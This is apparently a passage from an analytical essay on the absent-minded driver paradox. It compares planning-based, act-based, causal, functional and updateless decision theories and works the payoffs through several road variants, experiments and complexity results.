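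Deck and Sarangi tried to make individuals forget. They approached students in busy places such as the student union and gave them a handheld device that showed a road map for five seconds at a time. In that time, each student had to choose whether to exit or stay and also match a letter. Each map appeared twice, with the first choice applying to the first exit and the second choice to the second. A substantial number of students behaved in line with the paradox. However, students planning in advance could only choose to exit at both intersections or stay at both, while on the road they could in effect mix the two.

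Levati, Uhl and Zultan removed this difference in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. At both stages, participants randomised by deciding how many of 100 balls in an imaginary urn were marked "exit" and how many "continue". They first chose one mixture for each map, which applied to both intersections. They then saw each map twice among many others and chose a mixture each time. Participants exited more often in this second stage than they had planned. This held in four versions of the experiment and with ten sets of payoffs.

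This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people naturally treat their choice at the other intersection as fixed and see no reason to change their plan. But it is weaker evidence against action-optimality than it seems. At the best plan, a driver who holds his other choice fixed is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so exiting more often on one visit loses him nothing and is consistent with the theory. The theory doesn't explain, though, why so many participants departed from the plan in the same direction.

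### How far a choice reaches

Some positions lie between controlling only the present act and controlling everything that follows. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, lets an agent who reconsiders a plan change the present act and also behaviour at later information sets that the agent could never have reached by following the plan. The agent expects to do as planned everywhere else. Battigalli proves that every plan with the highest ex ante value passes this test, though some inferior plans pass too.

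Battigalli defends the restriction with a version of Piccione and Rubinstein's example of an agent who sees the result of a chance event and later forgets it. The agent can stop and receive 2, or go on to a final choice between Left and Right. Left pays 5 if the first result occurred, Right pays 6 if the second did, and a wrong choice pays nothing. The agent's best plan is to stop if she sees the first result, and to go on and choose Right if she sees the second.

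If she sees the first result, she would like to go on and choose Left for 5. Battigalli asks how she could bring this about. When she comes to the final choice, she will not know that she has departed from her plan, so she will choose Right and get nothing. The problem is even clearer if a partner makes the final choice, because the partner will take her going on as a sign of the second result.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for teams that cannot communicate, but they reply that someone may be able to pass on an order but not the reasons for it. An officer in the field may be able to signal whether to fire even if he cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion they drew from it. The decision tree alone does not show whether the situation allows such a signal.

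Halpern reaches p = 2/3 without limiting the driver's control. He assumes that a reviewing driver believes he is at the first intersection, which makes the review identical to planning in the bar. In the same paper, he proposes a richer model that can explicitly represent what an agent knows about the strategy it is using. Piccione and Rubinstein note that several respondents recommend the same plan for incompatible reasons. Lipman also describes the approach behind the original review, which leads to p = 4/9.

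### The argument over control

Aumann, Hart and Perry think it is a mistake to let the driver choose for both intersections while he is at one of them. They call the supposed link between the two choices a "mysterious psychic process" and say that, because he is absentminded, he can coordinate his acts only at the planning stage. In reply, Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious psychic process leads a driver to believe that a change in his present act is a one-off and no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. They find it no less mysterious that a rational person should act as if he were made up of independent agents.

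One of the two questions is whether the driver can commit his later self to a choice. Aumann, Hart and Perry have the stronger argument here for the problem as stated, because a driver with no memory aids cannot send an instruction from X to Y.

The other question is whether the driver's present choice is evidence about his choice at the other intersection. The rejoinder is stronger here, because Aumann, Hart and Perry's second premise is that the same reasoning applies at both. A driver who concludes that he should exit at one intersection has grounds to think he reaches the same conclusion at the other. They can answer that he reaches no such conclusion at p = 2/3, where he has no reason to depart from the plan. That makes their premises consistent, but it doesn't show that he must hold the other choice fixed when he evaluates a departure. If he has logical control, he cannot change one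 choice without changing the other.

Aumann, Hart and Perry also complain that Piccione and Rubinstein have yet to produce an explicit scenario that displays a paradox. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this demand to asking for an explicit barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. But they describe a device that would give the driver the disputed control. At each intersection, a computer program calculates the rational p. The driver can accept its answer, or erase the program and install one that continues with a different specified probability at this intersection and any later one.

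They suggest that a rational driver should always accept a rational program's answer. Suppose the answer is to continue with probability 2/3, and the driver considers replacing it with 1/3. If he believes that he accepted the program's answer at any earlier intersection, accepting is worth 1.6 and replacing is worth 1.8, as in the original review. The only answer he could not improve on by replacing it is p = 4/9.

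This device really does reach the second intersection, but in doing so it changes the problem. If the driver replaces the program at X, the replacement is already in place when he gets to Y, so it does some of the work of a memory aid. Always accepting is then no longer his best plan, even as judged from the bar. If he accepts with probability y whenever the program asks him, the ex ante value is

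1 + y - (2/3)y^2

Always accepting is still worth 4/3, but accepting with probability 3/4 is worth 1.375. When the driver follows this better plan, accepting and replacing are each worth 5/3 to him on the road, so he has no reason to depart from it. The temptation to replace the program is therefore a sign of a flaw in the original plan, which he could have found before setting out. Once he corrects it, the plan and the act agree again.

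## Can an act-based driver get stuck with a worse plan?

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann and colleagues summarize their earlier result that the decision which is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. The converse is false, because a driver can hold an action-optimal plan, find no reason to leave it at any intersection, and still receive half of what another plan would pay. This cannot happen with the usual payoffs, where p = 2/3 is the only action-optimal plan, but it can with others.

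### A road with two bad exits

Suppose the first exit pays 1, the second pays 0, and driving past both pays 2. The driver still cannot tell the intersections apart. The ex ante value of continuing with probability p is

(1 - p) + 2p^2

The slope is 4p - 1, so the value falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.875 at p = 1/4, then rises to 2 at p = 1. The best plan is to always continue, without randomizing.

Suppose he reconsiders only his present act and expects to continue with probability p at the other intersection. If he is at X, exiting yields 1 and continuing is worth 2p, because he gets the 2 only if he also continues at Y. If he is at Y, exiting yields 0 and continuing yields 2. If his probability of being at X is alpha = 1/(1 + p), exiting has an expected value of 1/(1 + p) and continuing has an expected value of 4p/(1 + p).

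| p at the other intersection | alpha | Exit here | Continue here | Ex ante value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Three plans are action-optimal here: p = 0, p = 1/4 and p = 1. A driver who always exits knows that he must be at X. He expects that if he drove on, he would exit at Y and get nothing, so he exits now and gets 1. At p = 1/4, exiting and driving on have the same expected payoff, so this plan is action-optimal even though it has the lowest expected payoff of any plan.

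The plan p = 1/4 is at least unstable. If the driver expects to continue slightly more often than that at the other intersection, he prefers to continue at this one, and if slightly less often, he prefers to exit. Always exiting is much more stable. Continuing here looks better only if he thinks the chance of continuing at the other intersection is above 1/4, and a plan is worth more than 1 only if p is above 1/2.

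The driver would like to do the same thing at both intersections here, whereas on the usual road he would like to do different things, so this is a coordination game. In Gilboa's version, two agents are equally likely to act first. If both exit, each gets 1, and if both continue, each gets 2. If one exits and the other continues, each gets 1/2 on average, because the payoff is 1 when the exiting agent comes first and 0 otherwise. So when both exit, neither can gain by changing alone. Gilboa ruled out the unwanted outcomes on the usual road by admitting only equilibria in which both agents behave alike, but on this road they behave alike in all three equilibria, so that requirement doesn't rule out any of them.

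The review that overturned the best plan on the usual road leads the driver to the best plan here. If he supposes that he can settle now what he will do at Y as well, then always continuing is worth 2 to him whether he is at X or Y. Since 2 is the highest payoff available, he switches to always continuing from any other plan, whatever his alpha. So he benefits here from assuming the control over later acts that Aumann, Hart and Perry denied him.

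### A longer road

A case with three identical intersections raises a different difficulty. dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, a forum post, takes it from the paper by Aumann and colleagues. The three exits pay 7, 0 and 22, in that order, and driving past all of them pays 2. The ex ante value is

7(1 - p) + 22p^2(1 - p) + 2p^3 = 7 - 7p + 22p^2 - 20p^3

Its slope, -7 + 44p - 60p^2, is zero at p = 7/30 and at p = 1/2. The value is 7 at p = 0, drops to about 6.31 at p = 7/30, rises to 6.5 at p = 1/2, and falls to 2 at p = 1. The best plan is to take the first exit (p = 0), but p = 0, p = 7/30 and p = 1/2 are all action-optimal.

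A driver who settles on p = 1/2 loses only half a unit per trip compared with the best plan, always exiting, but at an intersection p = 1/2 looks better. Under p = 1/2, his frequency beliefs are 4/7 for the first intersection, 2/7 for the second and 1/7 for the third, and exiting and continuing are both worth 50/7, or about 7.14. Under the plan of always exiting, he is certain to be at the first intersection, and the drive is worth 7. If he chooses between action-optimal plans by what they seem to be worth on the road, he therefore picks the worse one.

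Eight typical trips at p = 1/2 show where the 7.14 comes from:

| End of the trip | Trips | Intersections met on each | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Second exit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third exit | 1 | 3 | 22 |
| Past all three | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The payoffs add up to 52, or 6.5 a trip. The driver meets 14 intersections on these trips. If he writes down at each one what the trip will eventually pay, he records the trip that pays 22 three times, and his entries add up to 100, or 50/7 (about 7.14) per entry. No plan gives him an average of 7.14 a trip.

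dadadarren blames the very idea of a probability of being at a particular intersection. A commenter on the post disagrees, and I think the commenter's example settles at least this part of the dispute, because it gives the same average without any such probability. Imagine several selfish drivers, each assigned by lottery to one intersection that the car visits, and each paid according to where the car ends up. Each of them should use the average per decision, and the odds are ordinary lottery odds. The absent-minded driver is paid once per trip, so the average per decision is the wrong one for him to use when choosing between plans, even if his beliefs about where he is are sound.

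### Coordinating without a planning stage

Aumann, Hart and Perry knew that several plans can pass their test. They answer, in a line Piccione and Rubinstein quote, that "coordination can take place only before he starts out". In the bar the driver compares the action-optimal plans by their ex ante value and selects the best. On the road he takes that selection as given and finds no reason to depart from it. The forum post connects this with a general view that in games with several equilibria, a single player cannot choose which one everyone plays, so something outside the game, such as custom, has to settle it. For the driver, the plan he made in the bar settles it.

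The post objects that this is ad hoc. Separate people playing a coordination game may well all choose the equilibrium with the highest payoff, so one driver should be able to do the same at an intersection. This objection is fair on the road with two bad exits. Always continuing looks best from the bar and from either intersection, and it is hard to believe that a sensible driver would exit for 1 merely because nobody had agreed on a plan beforehand. The objection is weaker on the three-exit road, because "highest payoff" is ambiguous there and the driver has to know that he should rank the plans per trip.

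Some drivers have no planning stage. Gilboa's model omits it, and a driver might wake up at an intersection with a map. He can still work out which plan he would have chosen in the bar, but whether this helps him depends on what he may assume about the other intersection. Aumann, Hart and Perry's premise that the same reasoning applies at both intersections is not enough to show that he should continue, because a driver who exits at both also satisfies it. He must also assume that he ranks plans by ex ante value at whichever intersection he is reasoning. He can then predict that he continues at the other intersection, which makes continuing here his best act.

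But then the ranking of plans has done all the selecting. Dai's 2009 post on the driver asks why Aumann, Hart and Perry did not simply have him remember the best plan, or recompute it at each intersection, and carry it out. Dai's guesses at the reason include that this solution ignores the probability of being at X, which intuitively ought to matter, and that action-optimality came naturally to specialists in game theory. There is a better defence than either, I think. The act-based test was meant to show that a driver who controls only his present act has no motive to betray a good plan, and it does show that. It was never going to tell him which plan is good. (Evidential decision theory combined with halving does pick the best plan on both of these roads.)

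### When the best plan fails the test

Coordinating in the bar works only if the best plan is action-optimal. Board's counterexample shows that the best plan may not be action-optimal when information sets overlap.

The driver from the earlier example, who is on the usual road and recognises X but is unsure at Y where he is, has a best plan worth 4. If he gives each intersection a probability of 1/2 when unsure, he is tempted to abandon that plan.

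To find a plan that would survive his review, suppose that he continues with probability s when unsure. Exiting is worth 2 to him. Continuing is worth 4 - 3s if he is at X and 1 if he is at Y, for an average of 2.5 - 1.5s. The two are equal at s = 1/3, so this plan survives. He then gets home on two trips out of three and ends up at the motel on the third, for an average of 3. That is 1 less than the better plan would give him, and he can't recover the difference by planning in the bar because he will abandon the better plan on the road.

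An act-based theorist can reasonably blame the driver's faulty beliefs rather than the theory. But a policy-based driver with the same faulty beliefs does no worse for having them. When he compares his possible rules, "continue when sure, exit when unsure" ranks highest, and the ranking doesn't depend on where he believes he is when he reaches Y. Board also shows that when information sets can overlap, an agent with more information can do worse than an agent with less.

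### Hills, walls and flat ground

Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that an agent combining causal decision theory with thirding can settle on exactly the plans that are Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points of the ex ante value.

A KKT point satisfies a standard set of conditions for a maximum within limits. For the driver, consider the graph of the plan's value against p, which runs from 0 to 1. A point between the two ends is a KKT point if the graph is level there. An endpoint is a KKT point if the graph is level there or rises towards it. On the road with two bad exits, the slope is -1 at p = 0, zero at p = 1/4 and 3 at p = 1, so all three plans are KKT points. For an agent with more acts and more information sets, the condition is that at each information set every act the agent uses has the same slope, and no other act has a higher one.

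The match follows from the same link between slopes and visits that makes the best plan action-optimal. Comparing acts at an exit amounts to comparing slopes of the ex ante value, so an agent that does this considers only the first-order effect of a small change to its plan. On the road with two bad exits, the value is 1 - p + 2p^2. Near p = 0, the loss grows in proportion to p, but the gain grows only with p squared because the driver must continue twice to get it.

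Every local maximum is a KKT point, but an agent may also stop at a KKT point that isn't a local maximum, even though a small change of plan would help. In an example adapted from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent chooses Left, Centre or Right, and after Left it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already chosen. Going Left and then Right pays 5, and everything else pays 0. An agent that always chooses Centre gets nothing, and no single departure from Centre would earn anything either, so it has no reason to change. Yet if it chose Left and Right with probability 0.05 each, and Centre otherwise, its plan would be worth 0.0125. Choosing Left and Right with probability 0.5 each is worth 1.25.

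### What it costs to find a plan

The driver has two acts and one information set, so the value of a plan is a polynomial in the single number p, and its maximum is easy to find however many intersections there are. In larger problems, the best plan can be too hard to find.

Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any plan achieves a given value is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Computer scientists know of no fast method for such problems, and most expect that none exists. One of their proofs recasts a logic puzzle as a decision problem for a forgetful agent. Chance picks one clause of a long formula, and the agent is asked in turn whether each variable in the clause is true or false. It knows which variable it is being asked about but remembers nothing else, and it receives 1 if its answers make the clause true. A plan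 worth exactly 1 exists only if some consistent set of answers satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such a set exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

That agent has many information sets and is not absent-minded. But the problem is also NP-hard with a single information set if the agent has many acts to choose from. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no method can guarantee a value within any chosen margin of the best in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the tightness of the margin.

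Finding some plan that passes the act-based test is easier, though not easy. It is complete for a class called CLS (continuous local search), so it is as hard as any problem in that class. Roughly, these are problems of finding a point where small steps bring no further improvement, and such a point always exists. The result concerns approximate equilibria with a very fine tolerance, since exact ones may involve irrational numbers. It also requires an easily computed lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set that it visits at all, and the driver's problem has such a limit. No fast method is known for the whole class, but a problem in CLS cannot be NP-hard unless another widely held conjecture is false.

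This advantage disappears if the agent wants a good equilibrium rather than just any equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether some act-based equilibrium reaches a given value is again NP-hard. The best plan is an act-based equilibrium, so some equilibrium reaches that value exactly when some plan does.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that, with a looser tolerance, a single agent can find an act-based equilibrium in polynomial time. It also extends the analysis to several players, where the contrast is greater. In its forgetful penalty shoot-out, the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match. No pair of whole strategies is stable in this game. In equilibrium, neither she nor the goalkeeper could favour a side, but if she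 picks at random both times, her choices differ half the time. She would do better to settle on one side, which the goalkeeper would then cover.

Deciding whether a game of this kind has an approximate Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies is complete for a class one level above NP, so it would probably be hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly. Lambert and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists if each player controls only the present act. Finding one is complete for PPAD, a class that includes many ordinary problems of computing Nash equilibria.

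### An agent that cannot search every plan

Tewolde and colleagues ask whether easier computation is a reason to prefer the causal concept, at least for some purposes. It is a reason to accept a plan that satisfies the concept when no better plan can be found. Comparing an act-based agent that stops at a local optimum with a policy-based agent that searches all plans for the best one is a little unfair, since the second agent may not be able to complete that search.

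Suppose that the act-based and policy-based drivers both have little computing power and improve their current plans in small steps. On the road with two bad exits, either driver ends up always exiting if it starts below p = 1/4, and always continuing if it starts above. On the three-exit road the dividing line is p = 7/30, and a driver that starts just above it climbs to p = 1/2 and stops there, with a payoff half a unit below the best plan's. The results are the same if the steps are called changes of policy.

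A policy-based driver who always exits will switch if he is told that always continuing would yield 2 and checks the calculation. An act-based driver who assumes causal control can agree with the same calculation, but continuing at this intersection is still worth 0 to him as long as he expects to exit at the other one. Being told about the better plan helps him only if it also changes what he expects to do there.

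## What if the choice at one intersection also settles the choice at the other?

An act-based driver can keep to a bad plan because he expects to act badly at the other intersection, and under causal control his choice here cannot change what he does there. Under logical control, the two choices are linked because he reasons in the same way from the same evidence at X and at Y. If his reasoning had a different result at one intersection, it would have a different result at the other too. Yudkowsky built this idea into timeless decision theory, and functional decision theory later added a formula for it. A driver who accounts for this link chooses p = 2/3, unless he also tries to use a probability of being at X.

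### Choosing the output of a computation

Yudkowsky (2010) introduces timeless decision theory through Newcomb's problem. An agent may take a closed box, B, or take both B and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor that has always been right so far puts $1 million in B if it predicts that the agent will take only B, and otherwise leaves B empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice can no longer affect what is in B, but agents who reason this way find B empty.

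Suppose the predictor made its forecast by simulating the agent. The agent's deliberation and the simulation are then two runs of the same computation. Yudkowsky draws a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it influences, and adds a node for the computation's still unknown output. The agent imagines each possible output in turn, follows the arrows to see what else would be different, and returns the output with the best results. If the output were "take B alone", the simulation would have returned that too, so the agent takes B alone and gets the million.

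Logical control is narrower than correlation. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects them a little. Among carriers of the gene, 89 percent of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99 percent of those who don't. Among everyone else, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Chewing gum is evidence of carrying the gene, and therefore of a higher risk of death, so a simple evidential agent abstains. A timeless agent chews, because abstaining would not change who has the gene and would only remove the protection. The driver's two choices are under logical control because the same computation produces both.

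*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and a companion post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, describe an agent that holds fixed the starting conditions of its computation. According to the companion post, the agent recalculates everything downstream of the computation's output, including the predictor's past act. For the driver, alpha is also downstream of the output, so he must recalculate it whenever he considers a different p.

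### Grabbing the wheel

Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver tests p = 2/3 by calculating what exiting here would be worth if he still continued with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, and gets 1.6. On the timeless view, he is imagining one computation that returns two different outputs for the same input, which cannot happen. Yudkowsky grants that a timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, since it considers several outputs and its computation has only one. But the timeless agent does not yet know which of those worlds are impossible, whereas a causal agent could know that the world it imagines is.

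Yudkowsky also gives the causal theorist a reply, which is to let some outside force press the button and see what follows. In the driver's case, a passenger could grab the wheel at a randomly chosen visit to an intersection. The 900 trips used earlier include 900 visits to X and 600 to Y. If the passenger forces an exit at one of these visits, the driver gets 4 two times out of five, for an average of 1.6, as the causal calculation predicts.

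A driver who talks himself into exiting, just to see what happens, gets a different result. His reasons apply equally at X, which he reaches first, so he exits there and gets 0. Yudkowsky considers it an advantage of timeless theory that an agent can test the theory's predictions by trying something else. The causal prediction is also correct, but it describes an exit that doesn't come from the driver's own reasoning. The driver is trying to decide by reasoning, so the timeless prediction is more useful to him.

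### What timeless theory left unspecified

When Dai posted the driver's problem, commenters soon found faults in the reasoning that leads to p = 4/9, and Yudkowsky welcomed their replies as a solution. Dai answered that the real problem was to find a general procedure that made the right decisions and, if possible, made sense as an account of the driver's beliefs. Dai found it unsatisfying that updateless theory made the right decision without using a probability of being at X. Dai also asked whether and how timeless theory made the right decision, because Yudkowsky had not specified it formally enough for anyone to apply it mechanically. In 2016 Yudkowsky added a note conceding that Dai was correct and that he himself had misunderstood the point.

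The complaint was fair, because *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* has the agent choose as though it controlled every run of its computation but does not settle whether the agent should update on "I am at an intersection." It also doesn't explain what updating would mean for an agent who may make the same observation twice on one trip. The 2010 paper states the procedure in words and postpones the formal algorithm. Yudkowsky wanted to add steps related to ratifiability, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's requirement that a choice should still look best to an agent who knows it has made that choice.

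### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares supplied a formula for functional decision theory in 2017 and set it beside formulas for its two rivals. Under each theory, the agent picks the act a that makes an expected payoff as large as possible:

Evidential: E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

Causal: E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the payoff and x is what the agent has observed. The agent supposes whatever is to the right of the bar when it calculates the expectation. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest alone. A causal agent applies it to its own physical act. A functional agent applies it to the output of its decision procedure when the procedure runs on beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and observation x.

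In the first two formulas, the agent conditions on its observation, OBS = x. The functional formula has no such term, and x only identifies which output the agent is setting. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a causal agent responds to an observation by conditioning on it, while a functional agent changes the node on which it intervenes. The published functional formula is therefore updateless in this respect, although it ranks single acts.

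One of their examples, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, depends on this feature. The predictor fills B only if it expects the agent, on seeing two full boxes, to leave the 1,000 dollars behind. The agent sees two full boxes. If it conditioned on that, it would compare 1,001,000 dollars with 1,000,000 and take both. Functional theory recommends taking B alone, because an agent whose procedure returns "take both" would almost always have found B empty.

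Some philosophers reject that recommendation. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as the rational choice because it guarantees 1,000 dollars more, and describes the people who end up with a million as having chosen irrationally. The driver's problem avoids this dispute because nobody rewards him for being a certain kind of agent, and he does not have to ignore a million dollars he can see.

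Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they prefer a version of the theory in which agents rank whole policies. They say this makes a difference in some problems with several agents, but not in their paper. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), a later journal article, also presents the theory as a choice between outputs of the agent's decision function. Because the driver has only one possible observation, ranking outputs is equivalent to ranking policies in his case.

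The formula takes the graph as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such graphs from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They also lack a full account of how to reason about an output other than the one the procedure returns. Such reasoning is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336.

To avoid such impossibilities, they considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. This doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor forecast the function that the agent actually uses, so the agent would have to imagine a different forecast as well. It does help the driver if he imagines using the other function for the whole trip. He runs the procedure himself at both intersections, so he can compare a driver who continues with probability 2/3 at each one with a driver who continues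 with probability 1/3. Either kind of driver could exist, and the comparison doesn't require false arithmetic.

### Logical control on the highway

The driver has the same beliefs, graph and observation at X and Y, so the graph needs only one node for the output of his procedure, with arrows to his action at X and his action at Y.

If the output is a probability p of continuing, the driver continues with probability p at both intersections. His expected payoff is therefore the plan's ex ante value, 4p - 3p^2, which is highest at p = 2/3. (The formula assumes a finite list of acts, so strictly he is choosing from a finite list of weighted coins that includes one with p = 2/3.) He doesn't need alpha, and he has no separate value of p at the other intersection to take as given.

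The driver without a coin can use the same formula. The output "exit" is worth 0 and the output "continue" is worth 1, so he continues, as his best plan requires. He gets the same result if he reconsiders, whereas Aumann, Hart and Perry's test gave him no stable answer.

With logical control, the driver also avoids the bad equilibria on the other roads. On the road with two bad exits, he always continues, and on the three-exit road, he takes the first exit.

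These results assume that the driver runs exactly the same procedure at both intersections. For imperfect simulations, Yudkowsky proposes drawing an arrow from the computation to an event that only probably matches its output. He calls this a pragmatic solution and would abandon it if it led to bad results. In his own examples, he expects the advice to stay the same if a match is nearly certain.

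The driver's p changes a little, because he is choosing from a continuous range. Suppose that fatigue makes him drive straight on at Y one time in ten without thinking. Setting the output to p is then worth

p[0.9(4 - 3p) + 0.1] = 3.7p - 2.7p^2

This is highest at p = 0.685, slightly above 2/3. Exiting more often would help him only at Y, where his procedure now has a little less influence.

### Adding a probability of being at X

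Suppose the driver keeps logical control but also updates on his observation. This need not do any harm. If he takes the observation to be "I come to an intersection on this trip", it is certain whatever p is, and conditioning on it leaves 4p - 3p^2 unchanged. The trouble starts when he takes it to be "I am at an intersection now" and divides his probability between X and Y. He then values p at

alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1 - alpha)(4 - 3p)

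If the driver holds alpha fixed while he varies p, he repeats Piccione and Rubinstein's review, in which p = 4/9 is the only plan he would not want to change. This captures only half of logical control, because it lets his choice settle what he will do at Y but not what he may already have done at X. In his Arbital entry on the driver, which he last edited in August 2016, Yudkowsky traces the fixed alpha to the causal thought that the driver is either already at the second intersection or not.

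Under full logical control, alpha has to change with p. A commenter on Dai's post worked this out by putting alpha = 1/(1 + p) into the expression. Each of the two cases then contributes (4p - 3p^2)/(1 + p), and the value becomes

(8p - 6p^2)/(1 + p)

The slope is zero when 6p^2 + 12p - 8 = 0, which gives p = sqrt(7/3) - 1, or about 0.53.

| p | alpha | Value at an intersection | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
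| 4/9 | 0.69 | 1.641 | 1.185 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 1.667 | 1.250 |
| 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.670 | 1.275 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 1.600 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This driver does better than one who settles on 4/9, but he still averages about 0.06 less per trip than he would with the best plan. He won't discover the mistake by reconsidering either, because he has already used the right alpha for every p he compares and will get p = 0.53 each time he repeats the calculation.

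### Two visits, one payoff

The commenter who found 0.53 also explained why the driver should not maximise this quantity. A drive that passes both intersections involves two decisions but has only one payoff, and the calculation counts that payoff twice, once at each decision.

Suppose the driver writes down at every intersection what the trip will pay, as he did on the three-exit road. On 900 trips at p = 2/3, 300 end at the first exit and 600 go on to Y. The trips pay 1,200 in total. He makes two entries for each trip that reaches Y, so his 1,500 entries add up to 2,400, an average of 1.6.

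At p = 1/2, only 450 trips reach Y and the total payoff falls by 75 to 1,125. But the average of his entries rises to 1.67 (2,250 divided by 1,350), because the number of entries falls by 10 percent and their sum by only about 6 percent.

As the commenter noted, the driver should use the average if someone offers him a separate bet on his payoff at each intersection, much like the passenger with the lottery tickets. If he sticks to p = 2/3, a fair price for such a bet is 1.6. But he should not choose p by maximizing the average, even if he really does receive the payoff once per visit. In that case, he would want to maximize his expected total for the trip, 8p - 6p^2, which is highest at p = 2/3.

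### Adding up the visits

This total suggests a simple repair, which some of the commenters on Dai's post proposed. The driver adds his prospects at the two intersections, weighted by how often he reaches each, and does not divide by the number of visits:

(4p - 3p^2) + p(4 - 3p) = 8p - 6p^2

He gets the right answer, but only because the payoff at the first exit is 0. The sum still counts each drive once if it ends at X and twice if it reaches Y. This uneven counting doesn't change the answer if the drives counted once contribute nothing.

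Add 1 to every payoff, so that the first exit pays 1, the second 5 and the motel 2. Every plan is now worth exactly 1 more than before, and the best is still p = 2/3. But the sum over visits gains 1 for each visit and becomes

1 + 9p - 6p^2

This is highest at p = 3/4. If he adds 4 to every payoff instead, the sum is highest at p = 1, so the driver always ends up at the motel. The average per visit avoids this problem, since adding 1 to every payoff raises the average by exactly 1, but it gives the same wrong answer whatever constant he adds.

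Another commenter suggested counting payoffs at only one intersection, and claimed that either would do. Counting at X works for any payoffs, because every drive reaches X exactly once. But this amounts to planning from START, so the driver no longer uses his uncertainty about where he is. Counting at Y gives p(4 - 3p), which again is correct only because drives that never reach Y have a payoff of 0. If 1 is added to every payoff, counting at Y gives p(5 - 3p), and the best p appears to be 5/6, although the true best p hasn't changed. A driver can also count each drive once by dividing its weight among the intersections it reaches, which leads to halving.

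### Segal's recursion

One repair works for any payoffs and keeps both frequency beliefs and logical control. Segal (2000), in *Don't fool yourself to believe you won't fool yourself again*, suggests that the driver should take into account the utility he will actually have in the future, not the utility he should have. If he continues from X, he will reach Y without recognising it and will value his position there exactly as he values it now.

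A comment under Dai's post sets this out as an equation. Let V be the value that the driver places on being at an intersection:

V = alpha[pV + (1 - p) × 0] + (1 - alpha)[p × 1 + (1 - p) × 4]

V appears on both sides of the equation because a driver who continues from X now counts V again. In the earlier calculations, he counted 4 - 3p, his true expected payoff on reaching Y.

To solve the equation, put alpha = 1/(1 + p) and multiply through by 1 + p:

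(1 + p)V = pV + p(4 - 3p)

Subtracting pV from both sides leaves

V = 4p - 3p^2

This is the plan's ex ante value, so the best p is 2/3.

The commenter reaches the same conclusion but appears to make a slip. With p as the probability of continuing, the comment gives V as (1 + 3p)(1 - p). That expression is highest at p = 1/3, and it gives a driver who always continues 0 instead of the 1 he actually gets. It would be correct if p were the probability of exiting, so the commenter probably switched conventions partway through.

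The recursion works because each drive's payoff enters the equation only at the visit where the drive ends. Any earlier visit contributes V, and these terms cancel. The same holds for other payoffs and longer roads. On the three-exit road at p = 1/2, the recursion gives the true average per drive, 6.5, rather than the average per visit, 7.14.

It does need full logical control. If the driver holds alpha fixed, solving for V gives

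V = (1 - alpha)(4 - 3p)/(1 - alpha p)

This expected payoff rises with p when alpha is above 3/4 and falls when alpha is below 3/4. So the only plan he could keep is p = 1/3, which makes alpha exactly 3/4, and its expected payoff is just 1.

V is also an odd quantity for the driver to maximise. At p = 2/3 it is 4/3, although his frequency beliefs give him an expected payoff of 1.6. If he is at X and continues, his expected payoff on reaching Y is 2, but he uses 4/3 in his calculation because that is how he will value his position when he gets there. The only obvious reason for a driver who can work out the 2 to use 4/3 instead is that it brings him back to the best plan.

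### An act without an update

Yudkowsky gets p = 2/3 without such a repair. According to the Arbital entry, an agent using "the updateless form of timeless decision theory" finds it by the same calculation that anyone would make before the drive. The agent has to be updateless, because with frequency beliefs and the ordinary valuation it would arrive at 0.53. The entry also credits Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver with ignoring logical correlations consistently, whether the other intersection is ahead of him or behind.

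Arbital questions how that driver gets from his calculation to an act, since he needs a further rule to choose the value at which he is indifferent. Under logical control, he has a reason to choose 2/3, because any other output would lower his expected payoff.

This answers the practical half of Dai's question but leaves the other half open, because the driver finds the right p without learning how likely he is to be at X.

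He also finds it without ranking policies as such. Even at Y, he can compare the acts open to him there, and the best is to continue with probability 2/3.

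## What probability should the driver give to being at the first intersection, and does it matter?

A driver who can choose p without alpha may still want to know how likely he is to be at X, and the two standard ways of calculating this give different answers.

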